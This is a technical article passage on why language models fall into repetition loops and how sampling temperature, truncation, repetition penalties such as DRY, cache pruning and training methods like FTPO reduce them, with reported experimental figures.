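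Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They amplified features one at a time in three models and labelled those that produced repetitive text "repetition features". Amplifying these features causes repetition by definition, so the more informative result is that suppressing them reduced repetition. Yao and colleagues report that this did not harm the models' performance.

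### Can one neuron stop a loop?

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to make such changes permanent in Google's Gemma 4 models. These models often loop when listing many facts. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" for every remaining number.

Reversing the sign of a single neuron's contribution in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in 128 responses, but the team had chosen the neuron using the same prompts and random seeds. In 96 new responses, the change removed five of the six loops but introduced three others, leaving four. The number of responses that ended by themselves also fell, from 90 to 81.

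A second neuron improved the result for E2B, and the other models needed different changes. In 26B, which is partly made up of experts, the team switched off three of them. The table gives the results on 96 new responses per model:

| Model | Parts changed | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |

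For 26B, switching off randomly chosen experts worked about as well. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their search on six other looping responses from each model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they first found. They conclude that their method finds useful places to intervene but does not identify a universal loop circuit. Stopping a loop also did not always end the response. In another model, Qwen3.5-4B, changing 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 responses, but 54 of them still ran to the length limit.

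### The same loop from different causes

No single change works everywhere, perhaps partly because identical loops can have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways of getting the same repeated text from Pythia models. In the natural condition, the model continued the beginning of a human-written sentence and fell into a loop on its own, which happened for 82% of the 16,000 starting sentences. In the induced condition, the model continued from two copies of the repeated text, without the original prompt.

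The output was the same in both conditions, but the model was confident from the start in the natural condition and only after a few copies in the induced one. Part of this difference comes from the experimental design, since the first copy in the induced condition has no earlier text to make it predictable.

The attention heads are better evidence. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly each head favoured the next token of the loop over the likeliest alternative. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads favoured the loop token in both natural and induced loops, but in natural loops this effect peaked only once the context contained two copies. Another head favoured the loop token in natural loops and the alternative in induced ones. Most heads contributed a little to natural loops, while in induced loops some heads increasingly favoured the alternative.

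Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than copying starts a natural loop, and that the first repetitions then activate induction heads, the ordinary copying mechanism. The timing fits this explanation, but they observed the heads without switching them off. If they are right, removing induction heads would weaken an established loop without removing its original cause.

### Circular reasoning

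In reasoning models, a loop can start before any sentence repeats. Duan and colleagues call this circular reasoning, in which a model uses its earlier statements as premises for making the same statements again. Ordinary chat and base models had loops of statements on fewer than 3% of the LoopBench tasks, less often than any of the open reasoning models. Loops of digits, however, were common in all three groups. The commercial models in the study looped on 5% to 23% of tasks, mostly in digits.

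Digit loops have a simpler cause. A correct calculation may produce a long run of zeros or a repeating decimal, which fills the recent context with repetition before the model makes any mistake.

A statement loop usually begins at an impasse. Duan and colleagues tracked how the loop develops from there by representing each sentence as the model's average internal state and grouping similar sentences into 200 clusters. The model began to cycle through the same few clusters while its wording still varied, and it repeated sentences word for word only later. Deep in the loop, its internal state at a given word was almost identical from one repetition to the next.

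These measurements are better evidence for the order of events than for the claim about premises. They show that the sentences before a loop resemble one another, and that the model's attention to words such as "But" and "Wait" is unusually high just before verbatim repetition starts. They do not show that the model uses one statement as a logical reason for the next. The team analysed mainly two models and did not test whether changing the attention to those words would prevent the loop.

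Lazaridis and colleagues modified the two largest Gemma 4 models to suppress repetition. When they raised the token limit from 1,536 to between 4,000 and 8,000, the changes mostly replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction, which they call doom looping. The 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, at one point writing "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". They suspect that the model did not know the title, which suppressing repetition could not supply.

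Missing knowledge can also make a model repeat itself word for word. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Ivgi and colleagues in which models, as they became less certain, moved from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text, and finally to verbatim repetition.

### Removing the repeated text

A model's attention may also keep a loop going. Duan and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the beginning of the context and the most recent tokens, forming a V-shaped pattern. In a loop, the recent tokens are all repeated text, so the model bases its next token largely on that text.

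Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, tested what happens if the model loses access to that text. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache and uses them to attend to those tokens. When LoopGuard detects persistent repetition, it deletes the repeated tail from the cache but keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text and some recent text outside the loop. The team tested LoopGuard on two small models with greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. They also call their prompts LoopBench, but the dataset is different from Duan and colleagues'. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of responses looped. LoopGuard reduced this to between 1.3% and 2.7%.

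The result is strong evidence that the repeated text sustains the loop, but it does not show which component of the model is responsible, because deleting a token from the cache hides it from every attention head. LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per response on average, so the models often started repeating themselves again. Timing also mattered, since pruning the cache continuously instead of waiting for a loop still left 79.8% of responses looping. A cache method that keeps the tokens with the most attention did no better than the full cache, because in a loop those tokens are often the repeated ones.

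Memory therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of loop. The clothing classifier looped because its input contained no information about its earlier guesses. A looping language model has a complete record of its attempts, and LoopGuard helps by deleting part of that record.

An agent's record of its earlier steps can discourage repetition or reinforce it, depending on how the agent uses the record. In the star-graph experiments, one model learned from its training walks to avoid nodes it had already visited, while another learned to continue earlier repetitions. A record of a failed call can therefore help a tool-using agent avoid that call or lead the agent to repeat it.

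## Sampling temperature and truncation

LoopGuard ends a loop by changing what the model can attend to. A more common approach changes only how the program picks a token from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes escape from a loop more likely, but truncation can make it impossible.

### How temperature changes the chance of escape

Suppose a model in the middle of a loop has only two options for its next token. It continues the loop with probability 0.99 and leaves it with probability 0.01, so the odds of continuing are 99 to 1. In the softmax formula, dividing the scores by T raises these odds to the power 1/T:

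p_T / (1 − p_T) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

At temperature 0.5, the odds against leaving rise from 99 to 1 to 99² = 9,801 to 1, so the chance of leaving falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. At temperature 2, the odds against leaving fall to √99, or about 10 to 1, and the chance of leaving rises to about 1 in 11.

Lowering the temperature reduces the chance of leaving a loop more when the loop is more predictable. If the model continues the loop with probability 0.9999, halving the temperature cuts the chance of leaving from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 million. Self-reinforcement raises the probability of continuing with each repetition, so a low temperature reduces the chance of leaving most in a loop that has already run for a while.

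A real model has many ways to leave a loop, which makes leaving at low temperatures even less likely. If the 1% in the example is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each is far less likely than the loop token, and the total chance of leaving at temperature 0.5 is only about one in a million.

### How long a loop lasts

The probability Q of completing one more copy changes as a loop goes on. Let Qⱼ be its value when the context contains j copies. Chen and Wang show that, starting from k copies, the chance of at least m more is

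P(at least m more copies) = Qₖ · Qₖ₊₁ · … · Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

The text of the next m copies is known in advance, so their probability is the product of all their token probabilities. Grouping the factors in this product by copy gives one Q per copy.

Researchers can therefore calculate how long a loop would last, without waiting for one to happen, by feeding the model the repeated text once and reading off the probabilities. When Chen and Wang checked the formula by sampling, a loop survived in 78.9% of trials, compared with the calculated 78.6%.

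If Q is the same for every copy, the expected number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q). For a loop of 20 tokens at 0.99 each, Q is 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, and the model writes about 4.5 more copies. At 0.9999 per token, Q is 0.998, and it writes about 500 more, or 10,000 tokens. The next table applies both formulas to the two-option example, with a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1:

| Temperature | Chance of leaving, per token | Expected further copies | Still looping after 2,000 tokens |
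|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 9,802 | 490 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 2,120 | 105 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 710 | 35 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 4.5 | 2 in a billion |
| 1.5 | 1 in 22 | 0.7 | practically zero |

Between 0.5 and 1, a moderate change in temperature decides whether the loop fills the response or ends after a few lines.

Real loops are harder to leave than the example at temperature 1, because their probabilities keep rising with each repetition. Chen and Wang tested eleven models at temperature 1 without truncation. After 200 copies, the median chance of escape per copy ranged from about 1 in 10 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3-8B.

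### When truncation removes the exit

Truncation exists because language models have very large vocabularies. If the sensible next token has probability 0.999 and 100,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.001, the model writes nonsense once in 1,000 tokens at temperature 1. The combined probability of the nonsensical tokens rises to 2% at temperature 1.2 and 32% at 1.5. Truncation prevents this by removing the least probable tokens, but when the model is in a loop, these include the tokens that would end it.

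Unlike sampling with temperature alone, the other common rules can make a loop impossible to escape by removing every token except the one that continues it. Chen and Wang give the exact condition under which this happens for each rule. Let q be the probability of the loop token and r the probability of the most likely other token.

- Greedy decoding locks the token if q > r.
- Top-p truncation with a threshold p above one half locks it if q ≥ p.
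- Min-p truncation, which keeps every token at least β times as probable as the most probable one, locks it if q/r > 1/β.

Top-p truncation drops a token if the probabilities of the more probable tokens add up to at least p. Suppose the loop token is the most probable, with probability q. If q is at least p, every other token is dropped. If q is below p, the second most probable token is also kept. If some other token is the most probable, that token is kept.

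The three rules can disagree about the same probabilities:

| Loop token | Strongest rival | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | locked | open | open |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | locked | open | locked |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | locked | locked | open |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | locked | locked | locked |

In the third row, a model would leave the loop at this token one time in ten when sampling without truncation, and never with top-p truncation.

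Many programs also apply top-k truncation first, which keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling makes locking easier. If the loop token has probability 0.88 and the 20 most probable tokens add up to 0.97, truncating with k = 20 raises the loop token's probability to 0.907, just over a threshold of 0.9.

Truncation traps a model in a loop only if it removes the alternatives to every token in the loop. If even one token still has an alternative, the model has a chance to escape on every pass.

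### The order of temperature and truncation

Programs differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default. Temperature then changes only the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens, and if only one remains, its probability is one at any temperature. In such a program, raising the temperature in response to repetition, as some harnesses do, cannot break a loop in which truncation leaves only one token at each step.

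The Transformers library applies temperature first. A low temperature then sharpens the probabilities before truncation, so tokens lock earlier. For two options, a loop token locks when its log-odds reach T times the log-odds of the threshold. With top-p at 0.9, this gives the following locking points, measured in the model's original probabilities:

| Temperature | Temperature first | Truncation first |
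|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 82.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 90% |

With more than two options, the locking points in the middle column are even lower for temperatures below 1 and even higher for temperatures above 1. Lowering the temperature also lowers the locking point under min-p. With β = 0.1 and temperature applied first, the loop locks when the model's original probability for the loop token is more than 10 times its rival's at temperature 1, but only 3.2 times at temperature 0.5.

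### How often loops lock

Chen and Wang gave each of their eleven models up to 200 copies of 150 short texts, which included sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia and hand-written lines of dialogue, lists and code. They counted a text as locked if the model had no way out at any token of the last ten copies. The table shows the results for five of the models:

| Model | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 |
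|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 71% | 85% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 88% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under top-p truncation, Gemma-2-2B had the lowest rate of locking into a loop, and several models reached 100%. Half of the Wikipedia sentences locked within 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before truncation made locks form sooner in all eleven models.

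These lock rates describe loops that the researchers had already written into the context. A model generating its own text may leave a loop before it locks. Under top-p truncation, starting from three copies of the loop, the average probability of following it to the end of the measurement was 70% in Qwen3-8B but 0.09% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although the two models had similar lock rates.

This also explains why top-p truncation did so well with GPT-2 in the tests by Holtzman and colleagues. Truncation mainly affects whether an established loop can end. The responses in those tests were short, and few loops started because the temperature was not low.

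### Long loops without a lock

A loop that isn't locked can still be running when the response ends. In another test, Chen and Wang let models write freely in response to 24 prompts for structured output such as JSON, tables and logs. These prompts produced more loops than prompts for prose. They collected 360 responses per setting, each limited to 3,000 tokens. By default, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B both used a temperature of 0.6, with top-p truncation at 0.95 for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B also used top-k truncation.

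| Setting | Qwen3-4B: loops that reached the limit | Qwen3-4B: requested items produced | Llama-3.1-8B: loops that reached the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: requested items produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59 | 34.0% | 54 | 66.1% |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 30.4% | 40 | 65.3% |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 40.1% | 0 | 46.7% |

Removing truncation at temperature 0.6 made it possible to escape every loop but prevented only a minority of the long ones. Raising the temperature to 1 had a much larger effect, so low temperature was a bigger problem than truncation in these tests.

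### What a higher temperature costs

The same table shows that the side effects of escaping loops depend on the model. At temperature 1 without truncation, Llama-3.1-8B no longer looped to the limit, but it produced fewer than half of the items the prompts asked for. Qwen3-4B produced more items than before, probably because it lost fewer responses to loops. The share of its responses that reached an answer within the limit rose from 62.2% to 69.2%. The comparison does not show whether Llama would have produced more of the requested items with truncation at temperature 1.

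Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default truncation in their tests, and looping still fell as the temperature rose. So under ordinary settings, the models could usually still escape loops, or the loops did not start.

At very high temperatures, the accuracy of their star-graph models fell slightly because the model sometimes wrote a node that was not connected to the current one, and more attempts ran out of tokens before reaching the goal. On the easier graphs with short paths, where the model hardly looped at any temperature, a higher temperature only made its walks longer, because it sometimes sampled an unnecessary jump back to the start. An agent run at a higher temperature risks these errors and extra steps on every task, including those on which it would never have looped. A higher temperature also does not correct the model's errors in learning.

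### What developers recommend

Most providers of reasoning models advise against low temperatures, according to Pipis and colleagues. For the thinking mode of its 2025 Qwen3 models, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20, and warns that greedy decoding can cause "endless repetitions". With these settings, Qwen3-4B still looped until it reached the length limit in 59 of 360 structured responses. If a program applies temperature before top-p, the settings make a token certain to be chosen once the model gives it a probability of about 85%.

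Qwen has since raised its recommended temperature in at least one mode. For Qwen3 in non-thinking mode, it suggests a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. For reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode, the model card for Qwen3.6, released in 2026, lists a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a penalty on repeated tokens. A user called PhilippeEiffel points out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that two sections of the card give different settings.

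Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, from November 2025, recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The warning agrees with the measurements on open models, but the guide gives no figures for Gemini.

Some users disagree. A developer in the Google forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip* complains that at temperature 1 the model makes many unrequested changes to code, removing logic and introducing bugs. Lynchmark's *The Optimal Temperature for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.35* reports 231 automated coding tests in which the perfect scores clustered at temperatures between 0 and 0.5, but 1.8 also scored perfectly while 0.6 did not. This irregular pattern suggests that chance played a large part, so the tests are weak evidence for any particular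 setting. Short coding tasks may also give a model fewer chances to loop than long chains of reasoning.

The recommended sampling settings do not always prevent loops. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports trying many settings, starting with the recommended ones, and still seeing the model call the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times. The most stable combination was a temperature of 0.4 with a repetition penalty, but the model still began to repeat itself at around 30,000 tokens of context. A report on Google's forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, describes endless reasoning loops in 3% to 5% of requests when the developers sent more than 100 prompts at once. Neither report is a controlled test.

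### Services that fix the setting

Several companies no longer let developers choose sampling settings. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which TechDevNotes (2026) dates to 21 July 2026. These models ignore the parameters, and future generations will return an error if a request includes them. A developer who sets temperature to zero on Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore sees no error message but does not get greedy decoding. For more predictable behaviour, Google advises writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the advice to remove the sampling parameters.

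OpenAI fixes the temperature of some models too. GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and supports only the default of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, as they already had to for Fable 5.1. According to LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many model providers, Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default.

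Fixed sampling settings prevent developers from causing loops through greedy decoding, but they also prevent developers from raising the temperature to get an agent out of a loop. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* adds that custom frequency and presence penalties, which are commonly used to discourage repeated tokens, also cause an error. Developers using that model have to handle loops in the model's instructions or in the harness.

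## Repetition penalties and training against loops

A repetition penalty is more selective than a higher temperature, because it lowers only the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. It also works without randomness. Under greedy decoding, a model leaves a loop as soon as the penalty lowers the loop token's score below another token's.

### Penalties on single tokens

The three most common penalties apply to any token that has already appeared, whatever came before it. If z is the token's score and c the number of times it has appeared, the new score is:

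- **Multiplicative penalty:** z/θ if z is positive and z·θ if z is negative, with θ above 1
- **Presence penalty:** z − α
- **Frequency penalty:** z − α·c

The multiplicative penalty has a separate rule for negative scores because dividing them by θ would bring them closer to zero and make the token more likely. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) shows that this rule is flawed because adding the same number to every score changes the penalty's effect. That addition doesn't change the probabilities before the penalty, since the softmax function depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a loop token has a score of 10 and a new token has a score of 8. With θ = 1.3, the penalty lowers the loop token's score to 7.7, so the new token becomes more likely. If both scores start 9 points lower, the penalty lowers the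 loop token's score only from 1 to 0.77, which is still above the new token's −1.

Hollows ran five models with greedy decoding and a multiplicative penalty of θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, mostly because the two texts diverged early and stayed different. With a presence penalty, no token differed. A value of θ that works for one model may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

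The multiplicative penalty can also ruin structured text. JSON, a common format for data and tool calls, has to repeat its brackets, commas and quotation marks. On 200 JSON tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced valid output 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. The steep drop follows from the formula. The model's top token has a median score of 24.8, which the penalty lowers by 2.3 at θ = 1.1 and by 5.7 at θ = 1.3. A new token can therefore overtake a necessary comma when it is up to about 10 times less probable at θ = 1.1, and up to about 300 times less probable at θ = 1.3.

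Hollows restored the 97% by applying the penalty to the logarithm of each probability, which turns p into p^θ. But this version has little effect on probabilities close to one, which are typical of tokens in an established loop. A loop token with a probability of 0.99 stays more likely than an alternative at 0.01 until θ exceeds 458.

The presence penalty has a similar limit because it stays the same however often a token repeats. Chen and Wang show that if a model has two options and the program applies the penalty before top-p truncation at 0.9, a penalty of 1 raises the probability at which the loop token locks from 90% to 96.1%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 99.45%. Self-reinforcement often pushes the loop token's probability above these levels. In ten of the eleven models they tested, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the repeated texts locked.

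A frequency penalty grows with every copy of the loop. When it counted tokens over the whole context, no text stayed locked to the end. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. With that window and a penalty of 0.5 per occurrence, 56% to 99% of texts stayed locked across the same ten models. But a longer window penalises ordinary words more and more as a response goes on. With a penalty of 0.1 and a window of 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43.3% of the items that structured prompts asked for, compared with 66.1% without the penalty.

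### Penalties on repeated sequences

A ban on repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens) forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With n = 4, a model cannot write any sequence of four tokens twice. This makes verbatim loops impossible, but it also stops the model from repeating long names, quotations and formulas. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that the ban lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%.

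DRY (Don't Repeat Yourself), which Weidmann proposed in 2024, replaces the ban with a penalty that grows with the length of the repetition. Llama.cpp and several other programs for running models locally have adopted it. For each candidate token, DRY looks for earlier places where the token followed the same text that now ends the context. If the longest such match has m tokens and m is at least a, the token's new score is

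z − λ·b^(m−a)

The default values are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. A match of two tokens carries a penalty of 0.8 points, which roughly halves the token's odds relative to unpenalized tokens. A match of four carries a penalty of 2.45 points and divides the odds by 12, and a match of eight carries a penalty of 23 points and divides them by about ten billion.

DRY protects formatting with sequence breakers, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match cannot extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers.

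Weidmann and colleagues compared DRY with other methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had occurred before:

| Method | Steps that continue an earlier sequence |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Untargeted control | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
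| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated four-token sequences | 4.3% |

DRY reduced repeated continuations by 47%. The untargeted control, which changed the scores of randomly selected tokens as often as DRY intervened, had no measurable effect, so DRY works because it penalises the right tokens. The control is weaker evidence against randomness in general, because lowering a random token's score makes little difference if the model was unlikely to write that token anyway.

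A repeated continuation is not necessarily a loop, and long loops had little chance to develop in this test because the responses were sampled at temperature 1 and had at most 256 tokens. Still, human judges who compared 600 pairs of responses preferred DRY for avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the version without it in 7%, with the rest tied.

### Loops that DRY misses

The breakers that protect formatting from the penalty also protect some loops. Chen and Wang point out that if the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, a match inside the loop can never be longer than g − 1 tokens, so the penalty can never exceed λ·b^(g−1−a), however often the loop repeats. This limit is often low for JSON records, short lines of dialogue and lists of settings, because they have only short stretches between breakers.

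To test this, they inserted a colon after every g tokens in 40 sentences per model and fed the models many copies of each sentence. The table covers the sentences that locked under top-p truncation at 0.9 without DRY:

| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Probability at which a token is sure to lock | Sentences still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 97.3% | 94% |
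| 6 | 4.3 | 99.85% | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 99.99998% | 0.2% |

With semicolons inserted, which are not breakers, DRY stopped the repetition in all 2,843 sentences. The same limit appeared when six models wrote freely. All 199 loops that occurred with DRY on had at most seven tokens between breakers.

Removing the breakers would close this gap. It eliminated the loops of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on structured prompts, but the share of JSON outputs that were valid fell from 31.1% to 17.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 26.7% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

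### Counting repetitions

Chen and Wang's solution keeps the breakers and adds a second penalty based on how many times a continuation has occurred. For each candidate token, c is the number of earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before it, including any breakers. The search covers the last 4,096 tokens. Once c reaches 2, the penalty is

λ·3^(c−2)

With λ = 0.8, this gives 0.8 points for c = 2, then 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. The program applies the larger of this count term and DRY's own penalty.

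They tested the combination on five models with 1,800 structured responses per method:

| Method | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

The count term takes effect only after several repetitions, so it does not prevent loops from starting. The remaining loops ended after a median of six repetitions in Qwen3-4B and five in Llama-3.1-8B.

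Adding the count term to DRY lowered the total share of repetitive responses from Qwen3-4B from 21.1% to 14.4%, but some verbatim loops turned into near-copies. The share of responses that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of nearly identical lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

Both penalties apply even when the user wants repetition. When Chen and Wang asked the two models to repeat a text several times, success fell from over 90% to about 10% with DRY, and adding the count term made little difference. In tasks that required the same note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided an exact match but made the records wrong. In a stricter copying test, the count term alone recovered about half of the successes lost with DRY.

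### The disagreement about reasoning

Weidmann and colleagues conclude that DRY is safe to leave on by default, because it preserved the test scores of Llama-3-70B. Chen and Wang found substantial losses in two smaller models, both on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Accuracy without DRY | Change with DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
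| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 92.1% | −0.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 points | −1.0 points |

DRY starts to penalise matches after only a few tokens, and mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions. With DRY on, Qwen3-4B once correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2), then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that the model solved only without DRY, 58 reached the token limit with it on. The count term ignores short matches and changes accuracy only within the margin of error, which is good evidence that DRY's length-based penalty causes the losses.

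Harder problems may explain why the losses were larger on MATH-500, but not why the two studies disagree on GSM8K. The studies differed in how far back DRY searched for matches, with a range of 1,024 tokens in Weidmann and colleagues' study and 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. When Chen and Wang reduced the range to 1,024 on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B regained 5 of the 14.2 points it had lost, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear improvement. Model size plausibly explains much of the rest. A larger model may be more certain of the correct token, so a small penalty changes its choice less often. Neither study tested this by running small and large models under the same conditions. For small models that solve mathematical problems, the measured losses are a strong reason not to use DRY at its default settings.

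### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

Training can change the model's probabilities themselves, so they don't have to be corrected at every step as they are with penalties. An early method is unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019. It raises the probability of the correct next token, as ordinary training does, but adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for tokens that have already appeared in the context, where p is the token's probability. The model therefore learns to make those tokens less likely.

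Xu and colleagues found that unlikelihood training reduced repetition but did not remove self-reinforcement. Their own method, DITTO, trains the model on sentences repeated many times. If a token had probability pₙ₋₁ in the previous copy and has pₙ in the current one, the loss is

−log(1 − |pₙ − λ·pₙ₋₁|)

This loss is smallest when pₙ = λ·pₙ₋₁. With λ = 0.5, the model learns to halve the probability with each copy, the opposite of self-reinforcement. Half of the training updates use ordinary text so that the model can still repeat names and other useful phrases.

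The table shows the results under greedy decoding for models trained on Wikipedia articles:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The stronger form of unlikelihood training produced the least repetition, but Xu and colleagues report that its texts usually had little to do with the prompt. Human judges preferred DITTO's texts to these in 65% of comparisons. DITTO reversed self-reinforcement, but its greedy text was still far more repetitive than human writing. With top-p sampling at 0.9, even the model with ordinary training repeated only 1.4% of four-word sequences. For these models, sampling reduced repetition more than any of the training methods did under greedy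 decoding.

### Training on a model's own loops

Newer methods target the few tokens where a loop begins. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that a small correction there, such as changing two tokens, can often prevent the loop.

The most widely tested method of this kind is Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Paech, Roush and colleagues developed it in *Antislop* (2025) to stop models from overusing phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) adapts it to reduce loops, under the name Antidoom.

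The model first answers many prompts at a low temperature, and a program searches the answers for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. The token that starts the first repetition becomes the rejected token. Up to 20 other tokens that were plausible under the model's predictions at that point become the chosen tokens. Using several alternatives keeps the training from replacing one overused token with another.

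Training then raises the scores of the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one. Let Δ be a chosen token's score minus the rejected token's score. In the version that *Jais 3* describes, each chosen token contributes

w·log(1 + exp(2 − Δ)), where w = (2 − Δ)/2, limited to between 0 and 1

A chosen token adds 3.05 to the loss when its score is one point behind, 0.66 when it is one point ahead, and nothing once it is two points ahead. A second term penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, so that the model otherwise behaves as before.

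In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often started a loop were "the" (11.4% of cases) and "So" (4.5%). A model must still be able to use these words, so Antidoom gives less weight to the most frequent ones. It reduced looping in this model from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses to difficult mathematics and coding prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, looping fell from 22.9% to 1%.

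The team behind Jais 3, a family of six models specialising in Arabic, applied the method to much larger models in November 2026. They tested each model on 3,061 prompts that they had not used in FTPO training, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Reinforcement learning followed as the last training stage:

| Parameters | Before FTPO | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
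| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The Jais team used the same loop detector to select training examples and to measure the results. It detects only verbatim repetition, so it would miss a model that endlessly rephrased the same idea. The improvement still seems at least partly real, because test scores also rose. FTPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on Arabic tests by about two points, and Liquid AI's two models also scored higher. Since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code, Liquid AI attributes the gains to responses that now reach an answer instead of looping.

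FTPO also reduced loops in a model that transcribes Thai speech. In *VISAI OpenSpeech* (2026), the number of meeting transcripts with loops fell from 118 to 47, and the number that ran to the length limit fell from 37 to 2.

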